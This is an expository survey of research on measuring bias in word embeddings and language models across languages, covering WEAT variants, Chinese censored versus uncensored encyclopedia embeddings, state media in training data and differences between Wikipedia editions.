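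In the tests with African-American names, whether an effect appeared depended on the algorithm. GloVe embeddings associated European-American names more strongly with pleasant words, with effect sizes from 1.16 to 1.40, while fastText and CBOW gave slightly negative effect sizes that were not significant. Lauscher and Glavaš suspect that fastText's use of spelling fragments dilutes what it learns from contexts. But CBOW uses no fragments and its effect sizes were even lower, so something else must be involved.

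WEAT scores also depend on the kind of text. With GloVe, the score for instruments against weapons fell from 1.5 on Wikipedia to 1.0 on tweets, and the score for flowers against insects fell from 1.4 to 1.2. This sensitivity complicates comparisons between languages, but it makes WEAT useful for comparing two corpora in one language, such as censored and uncensored Chinese encyclopedias.

### Extending the test to 24 languages

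Six of XWEAT's seven languages are European, and all seven are spoken in countries with a good deal of digital text. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) extended the six tests to 24 languages besides English, including Bengali, Telugu, Thai, Tagalog, Vietnamese and two varieties of Kurdish. To build this collection, called WEATHub, native speakers corrected the output of Google Translate and added five words of their own to each category. The Greek speaker, for instance, added *anemone* to the flowers, and the Danish speaker added *chamomile* and *rose hip*. Because the additions made some lists longer than others, Mukherjee and colleagues changed the test statistic to compare the averages of the two groups instead of their sums.

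Correcting the machine-translated word lists changed the results. In Korean, the human translations gave larger effects than the machine translations in all six tests. In German, a gender bias that was significant with Google's translations was no longer significant once the lists included the human translations, the gendered forms and the added words.

WEATHub also extended the test from static embeddings to language models. These have many layers, each with its own vector for a word, and they often split a word into pieces, so there is no obvious single vector to test. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten ways of extracting a vector and based their main results on the average over all of the model's hidden layers. They favoured methods that produce widely varying cosines between words, since these methods respond more to changes in the word lists. This criterion doesn't test whether the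 vectors match people's feelings. The choice of method strongly affected the results. Chinese and Japanese showed clear positive effects in the hidden layers but mixed or negative ones in fastText and in the model's first layer.

They then compared DistilmBERT, a compact model trained on 104 languages, with BERT models for single languages. These are the effect sizes for flowers against insects:

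| Language | Multilingual model | Single-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.352 | 1.449 |
| Turkish | 0.084 | 0.692 |
| Thai | 1.062 | −0.629 |

The Chinese results barely change between the single-language and multilingual models. In Turkish, the preference for flowers over insects is significant in the single-language model and absent from the multilingual one, and the same happens with instruments and weapons (0.533 in the single-language model, −0.164 in the multilingual one). The Thai model places insects significantly closer to pleasant words than flowers. Mukherjee and colleagues connect this with the popularity of edible insects in Thailand and prefer the Thai model's result. If they are right, the multilingual model has erased a real difference.

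The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The study's Thai annotator described eating insects as common but didn't connect it with liking or disliking them. The English list of insects also includes cockroaches, maggots, bedbugs and mosquitoes, which people who enjoy fried crickets may still dislike. The single-language model may just represent rare flower names badly. A survey of Thai speakers, or a second Thai model trained on other text, could help settle the question.

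WEATHub also includes new tests, some of which show that results can depend heavily on the choice of attribute words. In ten languages, including Spanish, Korean and Bengali, DistilmBERT placed words about immigrants closer to disrespectful words than it placed words about non-immigrants, but the reverse was true in English and Hindi. A test comparing disability words with insults changed direction in Russian when the attribute words were switched from male and female words to pleasant and unpleasant ones. Mukherjee and colleagues caution that such results describe what a model has learned and may not match what speakers think. They also call WEAT an inconsistent measure because many of their results were not significant.

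### Lists written by native speakers

Greenwald's team picked frequent words with a single meaning, but even a correct translation can lose both properties, as España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022) point out in *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*. XWEAT translates the weapon *blade* as Spanish *hoja*, which can mean a knife's edge or a sheet of paper. A static embedding mixes the two meanings, so much of what the test measures for *hoja* is the pleasantness of paper. *Fiddle* and *violin* both become *violín*, so the Spanish list has one fewer instrument. In *Human Biases in Multilingual Models*, España-Bonet (2023) adds the example of *gnat*, which becomes the much less familiar *jején*.

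The items also reflect where the list-makers live. A flower that every student in Maryland knows may not grow in Anatolia, and Turkish texts may mention it rarely or only in botanical contexts. España-Bonet illustrates this with lists of 25 fruits, in which translating an American's list would not have produced a Brazilian's. The American included squash and pumpkin, the Brazilian included guava, cashew and jabuticaba, and a Briton included gooseberry and redcurrant.

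She and Barrón-Cedeño therefore asked volunteers to write their own lists of flowers, insects, instruments, weapons, and pleasant and unpleasant things, using words common in their culture. The task was difficult, and five of the 14 people in a pilot didn't finish. The collection, CA-WEAT (for "cultural aware"), has more than 100 lists in 26 languages. The experiments used 82 of them in nine languages: 24 each in German and Italian, 12 in Croatian, 10 in Spanish, 5 in English, 2 each in Catalan, Russian and Turkish, and 1 in Arabic.

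The flower and instrument tests were chosen to measure preferences that everyone shares. Research on smell had found that people across cultures largely agree on which odours are pleasant, with vanilla a favourite. If the preference for flowers over insects is equally universal, a good embedding in any language should reflect it, and its absence is a defect in the embedding.

The most important result is that effect sizes vary widely between word lists in the same language. With fastText vectors from Wikipedia, the 24 German lists had a median effect size of 1.1 for flowers against insects, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.4. For Italian, the median was 1.2 and the interval 0.4 to 1.6. Each interval is more than twice as wide as the range between English and Turkish in XWEAT. On vectors trained on English web pages, three of the five lists by American volunteers gave results compatible with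 no preference. A single translated list gives only one of the many results possible for a language, so the choice of words could explain most of the differences between the seven languages in XWEAT.

Native lists also tended to give smaller effects than translated ones, though the differences weren't significant. The way the words were chosen is a likelier cause than translation, because English shows the same drop with no translation involved. On English Wikipedia vectors, the original list scored 1.7 and the volunteers' lists 1.4, and on web text the scores were 1.3 and 0.9. The original pleasant and unpleasant words came from ratings by many students, while each volunteer relied on personal judgement. A stronger argument for native lists is that many can be collected for each language, and España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found that their median scores varied less between languages than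 the translated lists' scores did.

### The same amount of text for every language

To control for corpus size, España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño took about 1.7 billion words for each of the nine languages from a large collection of web pages. This was the amount available for Catalan, which had the least. They trained all the vectors with the same algorithm and settings.

With the translated lists, Turkish then showed the strongest preference for flowers over insects of all nine languages, at 1.5, compared with 1.3 for English. On Wikipedia, English had scored 1.7 and Turkish 1.2. The algorithm changed along with the text, from skip-gram to CBOW. This probably accounts for much of the English drop, since Lauscher and Glavaš had also found CBOW weaker on English Wikipedia, but it can't easily explain why Turkish rose. The native lists gave 0.9 for English and 1.0 for Turkish. Turkish did not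 come last in XWEAT's flower test because its speakers lack affection for flowers.

Arabic Wikipedia vectors scored about zero on the test of flowers against insects with both the translated and the native word lists, but 1.0 and 1.2 on instruments against weapons. The Arabic vocabulary lacked 14 of the translated words in the flower test. With only one native list to check against, it is unclear whether Arabic text describes insects unusually favorably or the test had too few good words.

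### Weaker preferences in multilingual and contextual models

Static embeddings trained on a single language all showed the expected preference for flowers over insects to some degree, except the Arabic Wikipedia vectors, which scored about zero. The preference was weaker when España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño trained one set of static embeddings on the nine languages together, and it nearly vanished in language models. The table gives median effect sizes for this test in the four languages with at least ten native lists.

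| Model | German | Italian | Croatian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, one language, Wikipedia | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Static, one language, equal web text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Static, nine languages together, equal web text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| BERT for one language, first layer | 0.1 | 0.3 | – | 0.5 |
| Multilingual BERT, first layer | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, first layer | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

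Most of the drop in the preference occurs between static embeddings and BERT, even when BERT is trained on only one language. Adding languages weakens the preference further in most cases, although Italian scores slightly higher in multilingual BERT than in Italian BERT. In the static embeddings, the drop from training nine languages together wasn't statistically significant.

In some models the preference reversed, and insects were closer to pleasant words than flowers were. XLM-RoBERTa's first layer gave −1.0 for Arabic, and a late layer of multilingual BERT gave −0.7 for Turkish. These large effects rest on only one Arabic list and two Turkish ones. In the four languages with ten or more lists, no model's median for flowers fell below −0.2, which is hard to distinguish from no preference.

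A weak score may also mean that the test used vectors that don't capture the model's preference. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño fed each word to the model without a sentence and added up the vectors of its pieces. Earlier studies of English BERT had put the words into sentences and found effect sizes of 0.22, 0.67 and 0.64 for flowers and insects, depending on the method. With isolated words, the original English list gave 0.5 in BERT's first layer and −0.1 in its next-to-last layer. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested isolated words, but averaged the vectors over all the layers and found effect sizes of about 1.4 in both Chinese BERT and DistilmBERT.

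Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, replaced the cosines in the WEAT formula with probabilities from a language model. They gave the model a prompt such as "These words are associated: rose and", recorded the probability of each pleasant or unpleasant word coming next, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. All ten of the original English tests came out in the expected direction in each of three models: GPT-2, Mistral-7B and a chatbot version of Mistral-7B. The scores for single words also correlated at 0.67 to 0.71 with the Ohio students' pleasantness ratings for 399 words, so these English models had learned which words are pleasant. Nobody has yet run this version on CA-WEAT's nine languages, so it is unclear how much of the weakening is a real loss and how much comes from testing isolated vectors.

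In newer models, the strength of the same association seems to vary by language, at least for social stereotypes. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-4 an implicit association test in Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish. The pattern across topics was similar in all five languages, with a strong effect for age, but effects were consistently low in French and unexpectedly high in English. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) found significant differences between English and other languages in many models for stereotypes about people from particular regions, and fewer for gender stereotypes. Language accounted for about 12% of the variation after an adjustment for baseline strength.

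### Whether a shared space lies halfway between its languages

Lauscher and Glavaš also joined their Wikipedia embedding spaces in pairs, using orthogonal mappings learned from translations of the 5,000 most frequent English words. They report that the effect in a shared space generally lies between the effects in the two original spaces. Pairing a language with English strengthened weak effects and weakened strong ones. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño looked for these intermediate effects but did not find them.

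Lauscher and Glavaš had to mix languages to test the shared space, because an orthogonal mapping doesn't change distances within a language. German flowers, for example, would score the same against German pleasant words before and after the mapping. They therefore made comparisons such as German instruments and weapons with Italian pleasant and unpleasant words. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño used one language's lists at a time. Their mapping program, VecMap, rescales the space as well as rotating it, so scores within a language could change.

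Mapping mostly changed the size of the raw scores. With the translated flower lists, mapping German to English doubled the test statistic from 0.7 to 1.4 but left the effect size at 1.0. With the native lists, German stayed at 0.4 and Spanish fell from 1.0 to 0.6. The English volunteers' lists had scored 0.9 on English text, so if mapping moved scores halfway toward the English score, German would have risen and Spanish would have barely changed.

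Even in mixed tests, which pair one language's targets with another's attributes, the halfway rule holds only loosely. Lauscher and Glavaš based it on averages over six tests. In their detailed results for instruments and weapons, only 20 of the 42 mixed pairings, counting ties, fall between the two languages' original scores. Turkish instruments and weapons scored 1.57 with Russian pleasant and unpleasant words, higher than either language alone. Russian instruments and weapons scored 0.71 with Turkish pleasant and unpleasant words, lower than either. These two scores would be about equal if each language contributed half of the preference.

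Lauscher and Glavaš's results apply to programs that rely on similarities between words in different languages, such as a search engine that matches German questions with English pages, but not to programs that work within one language, such as one that sorts German reviews into positive and negative.

### Explanations that España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño tested

Word frequency was one possible confound. Pleasant words are much more common than unpleasant ones; in the English web text, those on the original list occurred about four times as often. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño cite a proof that, for skip-gram and GloVe, such an imbalance alone can create an apparent preference. They used CBOW for their own vectors partly for this reason. They then checked whether languages with a larger frequency gap between pleasant and unpleasant words also had larger effect sizes.

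Across the nine translated lists (counting the English original), the gap in word counts accounted for about half of the variation in the flower test (R² = 0.493) and a third in the instrument test (R² = 0.334). The relationship disappeared when the researchers added the 82 native lists (R² = 0.001 and 0.008), so they conclude that word counts are not responsible for the variation.

This conclusion is a little too strong. Over half of the 91 lists are German or Italian, so the pooled test mainly shows that volunteers who choose more frequent pleasant words don't get larger effects. It gives much less information about differences between the nine languages. In her talk, España-Bonet raised the possibility of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. With only nine points, an R² of 0.493 could also depend heavily on one or two languages.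 Counts may partly explain the differences between languages, but the data are too sparse to show it.

Another possible explanation was a mismatch in shape between the embedding spaces. Two spaces have the same shape, or are isomorphic, when the distances between words in one match the distances between their translations in the other. If a model forces spaces of different shapes together, it may distort both. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño compared each language's space with the English one using the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which measures how much the distances within two sets of points differ under the best possible matching. Larger mismatches went with smaller effects, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.29, which accounts for about 10% of the variance. A second measure, based on networks of nearest neighbours, gave similar results, though the two measures correlated only moderately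 with each other (0.47).

Individual cases show that the shape of an embedding space explains little about the size of the effect. The Italian part of multilingual BERT's first layer had the smallest mismatch with English of any space measured, 0.17, but its median effect for flowers was only 0.4. Spanish static vectors mapped without a dictionary had one of the largest mismatches, 1.95, but a larger effect, 0.6. In her talk, España-Bonet ruled out shape as the reason.

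Shared spelling may be part of the answer for static embeddings. When a program trains on a mixture of languages, two words with the same spelling get the same vector. English *gift* is on WEAT's pleasant list, but German *Gift* means poison, which is on the unpleasant list. A program that ignores capital letters would give both words the same vector. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño mention shared spellings as a possible influence on the counts, and their results contain a hint of a wider effect. When they trained nine languages together, the native-list scores for flowers fell in every language written in the Latin alphabet except German. The median for the five English lists fell from 0.9 to 0.1. Arabic and Russian share almost no spellings with the others, and their scores rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 0.8, respectively.

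Arabic and Russian have only three lists between them, so they provide little evidence. The original English list also stayed at 1.3 in the nine-language space even though it contains *gift*. A simple way to test the idea would be to train the nine languages together again with a language tag on every word, so that no two languages could share a vector.

Spelling can't explain the results from language models, where Arabic has one of the largest reversals and even monolingual BERT loses much of the preference. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño suspect that building words out of pieces harms their meaning, but they did not test this. About 90% of the variance in effect sizes therefore remains unexplained, and some of it must come from disagreement between the word lists. There is also no agreed value that *d* should have in any language, so it is impossible to say whether German at 0.4 is too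 low or Spanish at 1.0 is too high.

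## Chinese embeddings trained on censored and uncensored encyclopedias

Comparing embeddings from two languages changes both the language and the training text. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, changed only the text. They ran association tests on Chinese word vectors trained with the same algorithm on three corpora: Chinese Wikipedia, its mainland competitor Baidu Baike, and the *People's Daily*, the Chinese government's mouthpiece. If *democracy* is closer to unpleasant words in one set of vectors than in another, the difference almost certainly comes from the text.

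### Two encyclopedias with different rules

The Chinese government has blocked Chinese Wikipedia on and off since the site opened in 2001, and completely since May 2015. Mainland readers can get around the block with a virtual private network, but Yang and Roberts cite evidence that very few do. Baidu Baike, owned by the search company Baidu, operates legally and has to follow the censorship rules. It reviews every edit before publication and makes editors register their real names, while Wikipedia posts edits immediately and allows anonymous editors. For pages on national leaders, politics and the military, Baidu Baike accepts only government outlets as sources.

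Some subjects have no page on the site. When Yang and Roberts tried to create entries for the "June Fourth Movement" (the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests) and for Wu'erkaixi, one of the student leaders, the site returned an error.

Baidu Baike had 16 million entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Censorship probably widened this gap. After an earlier block in 2005, even editors outside the mainland contributed less to Chinese Wikipedia, having lost many of their readers. Developers who want a large Chinese corpus therefore have a practical reason to choose the censored encyclopedia, and its embeddings also do better on some language tasks.

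Yang and Roberts used an existing collection of word vectors from *Analogical Reasoning on Chinese Morphological and Semantic Relations* (2018), for which Li, Zhao and colleagues had run skip-gram on each corpus to get 300 numbers per word. *Chinese Word Vectors*, the guide to the collection, lists the same settings for every corpus, including a context window of five, so window size can't explain any differences between the sets of vectors.

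### Choosing the words

The target words fell into two broad groups, democratic ideas and subjects of propaganda. The first covered freedom and equality, elections, and collective action such as protests and petitions. The second covered social control and surveillance, the Communist Party, historical events that involved it, people it praises, and people it denounces.

For most categories, three native Chinese speakers agreed on one representative word, such as the Chinese for *election*. Yang and Roberts then took its 50 nearest neighbours in the Wikipedia space and 50 in the Baidu Baike space. From these 100, they kept words that meant the same as the representative word or named a part of what it describes, and dropped words specific to another country, such as *Japanese Diet* (Japan's parliament). Drawing on both spaces keeps the list from favouring one encyclopedia's way of writing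 about elections, and leaves the researchers less freedom to pick words that suit their theory. For historical events and denounced figures, they used the names.

The study compared the target words with two lists of attribute words. The first list was used to test for a particular political message. It came from research on Chinese propaganda, which presents China's system as stable and prosperous and Western democracy as chaotic and declining. Its positive words were synonyms of *stability* and *prosperity*, and its negative words were synonyms of *chaos*, *decline* and *instability*. The second list, used to test for overall favourability, was a general dictionary of positive and negative Chinese words, without the neutral ones.

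### Testing one set of words in two spaces

Yang and Roberts adapted WEAT to compare one set of target words in two spaces, rather than two sets in one space. They gave each word a WEAT score in each space, then calculated the effect size with the same formula as before, replacing the flowers' scores with the Baidu Baike scores and the insects' scores with the Wikipedia scores.

Suppose *vote* and *ballot* score 0.10 and 0.04 in Wikipedia, and 0.06 and 0.00 in Baidu Baike. The averages are 0.07 for Wikipedia and 0.03 for Baidu Baike, and the standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.036, so the effect size is −0.04/0.036, or about −1.1. Neither word is closer to the negative list than to the positive list in either space. The negative effect size means only that the words are less positive in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia. It doesn't show which encyclopedia is nearer to a neutral description.

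Rotating a space doesn't change the cosines between its vectors, but moving its centre does. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 3 to every number turns them into (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, although the two points are as far apart as before. A space centred far from the origin would therefore produce high cosines between all its words. To prevent this, Yang and Roberts standardized each space. For each of the 300 positions in the vectors, they subtracted the average over all words and divided by the standard deviation. They also kept only words that both vocabularies contained, which removed six target words.

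Unlike the subtraction, the division makes the result depend slightly on the space's arbitrary orientation, because it rescales each axis separately. This probably matters little with 300 axes of broadly similar spread.

### What the two sets of vectors had learned

These are the effect sizes for Baidu Baike against Wikipedia. Positive numbers mean that Baidu Baike's vectors are more favourable.

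| Target words | Stability and prosperity against chaos and decline | General positive against negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Denounced figures | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The largest differences concern the Communist Party. The Party's vocabulary scored higher in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, and the difference of 1.39, out of a maximum of 2, means that the scores overlapped fairly little. For democracy, both lists show a medium-sized difference, with higher scores in Wikipedia.

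The word *freedom* has more favourable associations in Wikipedia than in Baidu Baike when measured with the propaganda list, but the general dictionary shows no difference. Baidu Baike's text seems to connect freedom with disorder more than Wikipedia's does, without being less favourable to it in general. This fits the official message, since the Party counts freedom among the "core socialist values" but warns against Western political systems.

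The last row, for people whom the Party denounces, is harder to interpret. Their names have much less favourable associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia on the propaganda list, as expected, but more favourable ones on the general list. Yang and Roberts attribute the second result to a lack of text about these people in Baidu Baike. Skip-gram requires many examples of a word to position it accurately, and a dissident without an article is mentioned only in passing, so a few sentences can determine the name's position.

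Wikipedia's fuller coverage may add to the effect. A sympathetic account of a dissident's life mentions arrest, prison and illness, and these words move the name's embedding closer to those on the negative word list. An association score can't distinguish hostility towards a person from reports of bad things that happened to that person, so deleting the reports could raise the score.

### The headline experiment

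Many programs start from ready-made embeddings and learn a specific task from a smaller set of labelled examples. To see whether differences between embeddings change what such programs do, Yang and Roberts built classifiers to label the sentiment of Chinese news headlines. They trained the classifiers on the same labelled headlines, changing only the embeddings, and tested them on 12,669 headlines that they had collected.

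An invented example shows how two programs trained on the same labels can classify a headline differently. One uses embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the other uses embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, and both learn that "Harvest brings prosperity" is positive and "Flood causes chaos" is negative. In both embedding spaces, *prosperity* is (4, 1) and *chaos* is (1, 4), so both programs learn to label a headline positive when the first number in its average word vector is larger than the second. They then classify "Villagers prepare election", though neither was trained on a headline about elections. *Villagers* and *prepare* are (2, 2) in both spaces, but *election* is (3, 2) in the Wikipedia space and (2, 3) in the Baidu Baike space. The Wikipedia program gets an average of (2.33, 2) and labels the headline positive, while the Baidu Baike program gets (2, 2.33) and labels it negative.

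In the experiment, classifiers using Baidu Baike vectors and those using Wikipedia vectors had nearly equal overall accuracy. But the Baidu Baike classifiers tended to err more towards negative labels on headlines about democracy, and more towards positive labels on headlines about the Communist Party. Predictions also differed significantly for headlines about freedom, elections, collective action, social control, political figures and historical events.

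Two programs that classify headlines as good or bad news can be equally accurate but make opposite errors. Given 100 headlines about elections and 100 about the Party, one program might mistake ten good headlines about elections for bad news and ten bad headlines about the Party for good news, while the other makes the reverse mistakes. Both would be right 90% of the time, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. But a company that used the first program to summarize public opinion would report less enthusiasm for elections than the headlines expressed.

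### Other differences between the encyclopedias

Graeme Hirst, a computational linguist, objected in press coverage of the study that the two encyclopedias differ in more than censorship, and Yang and Roberts conceded this.

Different people write Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. Most Chinese Wikipedia editors were from the mainland in 2014, according to Fast Company Middle East, but the site has since relied on growing numbers of editors in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese editors who write about elections have probably voted in some. The two encyclopedias also differ greatly in size, and Baidu Baike is a commercial product.

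Missing articles are also hard to attribute to the censors. In *Who's the Boss?* (2013), Citizen Lab matched thousands of Chinese Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in Baidu Baike and Hudong, another mainland encyclopedia, to look for gaps in content. It stressed how difficult censorship is to identify when many people share oversight. A gap could come from an official order, a nervous company, a cautious volunteer or a lack of interest.

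The effect sizes therefore measure the whole difference between the two encyclopedias. Censorship accounts for an unknown part of it, though probably not a small one. The biggest differences concern the subjects that Chinese rules single out, and some of the rival explanations are themselves results of censorship. For example, Wikipedia has few mainland editors partly because the government blocks it. The headline classifier makes the same errors whatever the cause, but showing that censorship specifically is responsible requires a comparison with topics that censors ignore, or an experiment that adds state-approved text to a model and changes nothing else. Researchers have since tried both on large language models.

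### The same Chinese question in two scripts

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, compared answers to questions written in Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. A question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, so translation can't explain a difference in the answers. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in northwestern China, the answer in Simplified characters described music, dance and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. The answer in Traditional characters described surveillance, camps and genocide.

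Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers sent requests of the form "Tell me about X" to seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, ten times each in both scripts. The subjects included 582 censored keywords, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive topics. As a control, they added 491 random nouns with no political meaning. Cultural differences between the regions should also affect answers about ordinary nouns, while censorship should mainly affect answers about the sensitive subjects.

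Ahmed and colleagues measured sentiment in two ways. First, a classifier gave each answer a positive and a negative score, and the sum of the two measured how opinionated the answer was. Answers to Simplified Chinese prompts about sensitive subjects were significantly less opinionated in four of the seven models. A test comparing only positive with negative sentiment would miss this slant toward flatter language. Second, they trained embeddings on the answers and compared the subjects with 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives, which showed a significant difference in three models.

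For the third measure, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish 587,819 Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles, then used it to judge whether a model's answer resembled censored text. It told the encyclopedias apart with 99.98% accuracy. Few articles concern anything political, so such high accuracy suggests that the classifier learned house style as well as censorship. It was less accurate on news articles, labelling 93% of Chinese state media articles as censored and 87% of the *New York Times*'s Chinese articles as uncensored. These outlets also differ in more than censorship, so Hirst's objection applies to this check too. In four models, answers in Simplified Chinese resembled censored text significantly more often.

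Only GPT-4o showed the expected difference on all three measures when the prompts were in Chinese, though every model showed it on at least one. Across all the models, prompts in Traditional Chinese drew 9,835 refusals and prompts in Simplified Chinese drew 7,850. Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant gap in either direction as possible evidence of censorship, but more refusals in Traditional, the freer region's script, are weak evidence that censorship shaped a model.

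### Adding state media to a model

Yang and Roberts later worked with five other researchers on *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports six studies, one of which changes the training text directly. In that study, they continued training Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, on one of three corpora: news articles scripted by the Chinese state, other articles from state-controlled outlets, or general Chinese web text. They then asked it about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared each answer with the original model's. If the extra training had no effect, the new answer would be the more favourable one half the time.

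After the model had trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its new answer was more favourable to the government in about 80% of comparisons. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, part of the project's companion site, shows that all three corpora shifted the model's answers in this direction, with scripted articles having the largest effect, then other state media, then general web text. The scripts therefore account for only part of the rise from 50% to 80%, because any Chinese web text, which itself contains state media, would have caused some of it. Llama 2 had also learned mostly from English, so a few thousand Chinese articles may have changed its answers more than they would change those of a model already trained on plenty of Chinese.

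The change also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar scripts, such as Japanese and Traditional Chinese. Part of the slant therefore carries over between the two Chinese scripts, so the comparison by Ahmed and colleagues may understate the slant.

This experiment answers Hirst's objection better than any comparison of encyclopedias can, because the model, the questions and the training method stayed the same. It shows that state-scripted text can cause a favourable slant. Whether it has done so in commercial models depends on how much of it was in their training data, which their developers don't publish.

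Waight and colleagues approached that question indirectly by searching CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for documents that resemble known state texts. They split each document into runs of five consecutive words, calculated its cosine similarity to the state texts, and counted a cosine of at least 0.2 as a match. Of 189.5 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention the Party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee), 24% matched. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, another part of the companion site, puts the overall share at about 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia and 16 times that of Baidu's sites. The encyclopedias that Yang and Roberts compared are thus a tiny part of this collection, and state news has much more influence on how it describes the Party.

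Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, commercial models also produced the second half 3–10% of the time. This was at least as often as for general web text, which suggests that their training data included such articles. The models were more favourable to China's government when asked in Chinese. In a blind comparison of answers from GPT-3.5, human raters chose the Chinese-language answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, their choices didn't differ meaningfully from chance, so Chinese answers aren't more positive in general.

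The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. When the team repeated them with current models in 2026, every model still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed state media phrases far more often than the older ones had.

### Restrictions that companies add

A government can influence a model through regulation as well as through its training text. Since August 2023, China has required companies to keep banned political content out of their models' answers. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the four models made in China refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, and the five American models refused at most 2.8%.

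All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese-made and American models. If censored training text were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese. The gap between Chinese-made and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu conclude that training text can't explain the whole gap and that deliberate restrictions are a likely factor, though they caution that their study doesn't establish the cause.

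A slant in a Chinese-made model may therefore come from its developers as well as its corpus. Either could explain one of the researchers' examples. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, a Chinese-made model described a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The model might have invented this answer because its training text contained almost nothing about Liu. Yang and Roberts suspected that the same kind of shortage caused their odd result for denounced figures.

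### Languages with little other text

The pattern also appears in other languages. Waight and colleagues asked models about the governments of 37 countries, in English and in each country's own language. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured the government compared with the English ones. The answers differed little for countries with the freest press. This correlation supports the explanation from the Chinese experiment but does not prove that it holds elsewhere, because countries with a free press also differ from the others in wealth, history and much else.

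*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much state media is available for models to learn from. The researchers searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public collections of web text for training models, for pages from the websites of known state outlets. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. "State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so the table also shows how much of this text came from outlets whose content a government controls.

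| Language | State media, share of all pages | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Controlled outlets thus supplied about a tenth of the Uyghur pages. The list of controlled outlets includes American ones, such as Voice of America, as well as Chinese ones.

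For Chinese, the share of state media was only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different collections and different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues searched for state media text, including copies on other sites. Because Li and colleagues' method misses those copies, their figures for the other languages may also be too low.

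The proportion of English state media pages that came from controlled outlets also rose, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump came mainly because independent broadcasters began to block web crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly didn't. State media as a whole made up only 0.19% of English pages by 2025.

Li and colleagues also compared how Russian and Ukrainian state media describe the same events. In English, a Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Embeddings trained only on articles like the Russian one would place *Crimea* near words of reunion, while training only on articles like the Ukrainian one would place it near words of seizure. There is so much other English text that neither version is likely to dominate. In Uyghur or Belarusian, a few outlets supply a sizeable share of a model's training text, and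 there may be no second corpus large enough to expose the slant by comparison, as Wikipedia did for Baidu Baike.

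## How Wikipedia's language editions describe the same people and wars

Text can have a slant even when no government controls it. Volunteers write each language edition of Wikipedia largely independently, and the editions often describe the same person or battle differently. These differences matter for embeddings because Wikipedia is a standard training corpus. The main results of the 41-language comparison and the seven-language association tests came from vectors trained on it. *War and Pieces* (Smith and Lee, 2022) points out that programs that combine several editions tend to assume they all present the same content.

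### Power, agency and sentiment in verbs

In 1952 Britain prosecuted the mathematician Alan Turing for being gay, and he then underwent hormone injections. The English Wikipedia article said that he "accepted" the injections, the Spanish article that he chose them (*escogió*), and the Russian article that he preferred them (*предпочёл*). Park, Yan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* that *accepted* suggests he had little control, while the other two verbs present the injections as his own decision.

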